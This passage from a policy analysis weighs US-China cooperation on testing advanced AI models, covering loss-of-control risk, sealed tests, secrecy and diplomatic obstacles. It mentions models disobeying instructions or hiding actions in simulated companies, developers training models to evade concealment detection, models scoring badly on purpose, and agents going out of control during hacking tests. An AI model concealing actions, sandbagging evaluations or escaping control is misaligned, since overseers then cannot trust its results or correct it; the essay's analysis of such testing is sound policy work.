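The two governments also share an interest in preventing loss of control. In his November speech, Bessent mentioned both testing and keeping human judgement in command. China's commerce and science ministries cited the risk of AI escaping control as one reason for their draft export rules, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Testers could place a model in a simulated company, without using any real secrets, and see whether it disobeyed instructions or hid its actions. But a developer that knew how testers detect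 concealment could train a model to avoid detection. Loss of control is also hard to separate from hacking, since the British institute's agents that went out of control in July were taking hacking tests.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses subjects for cooperation by whether working together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give either side an opportunity to cause harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. By the same criteria, a joint study of how to build a secure sandbox is a good choice and a realistic hacking test is a poor one.

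Starting with biology would not address Chinese officials' worries about Mythos, and they might see little point in a programme that never went on to test models' hacking abilities.

### Objections to testing between rivals

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His view is a good argument against starting with a treaty on testing, but it also supports trials on open models, which would give both countries some of the missing data.

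Another objection is that tests would leak secrets. The risk is serious if testers get the weights or the model without its safeguards, but much smaller if the institutes share only general methods or test models that are already public. Opponents might still worry that small exchanges would create pressure for deeper access. To address this, each government could approve every new kind of access separately, and companies could refuse to take part.

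Tests could also falsely reassure a government if a rival's model scored badly on purpose, or if the testers never looked for the ability that later caused harm. One precaution would be to publish, with every result, what the test could not have detected. In the example with 200 tasks, the testers would report that they might have missed a difference of less than 10 points and had not checked for deliberate underperformance. Politicians may ignore such warnings, as Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did when he drew sweeping conclusions from CAISI's first report on DeepSeek.

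It is also doubtful that either government would keep its word. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. An equally vague promise about testing would be worth little. A sealed test is more useful because the other side can check its scores after the release, at least for open models.

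The two governments also want different things from the talks. In May Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be having discussions if China were ahead in AI. He also said Washington would put American best practices and values into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials could easily see an exchange of best practices on Bessent's terms as a request to adopt American rules.

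The US government's willingness to talk may depend on its lead in AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. That lead may be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily. If Chinese models catch up, American agencies will have more to learn from seeing them before release, but Trump may find it harder to defend talks with Beijing at home.
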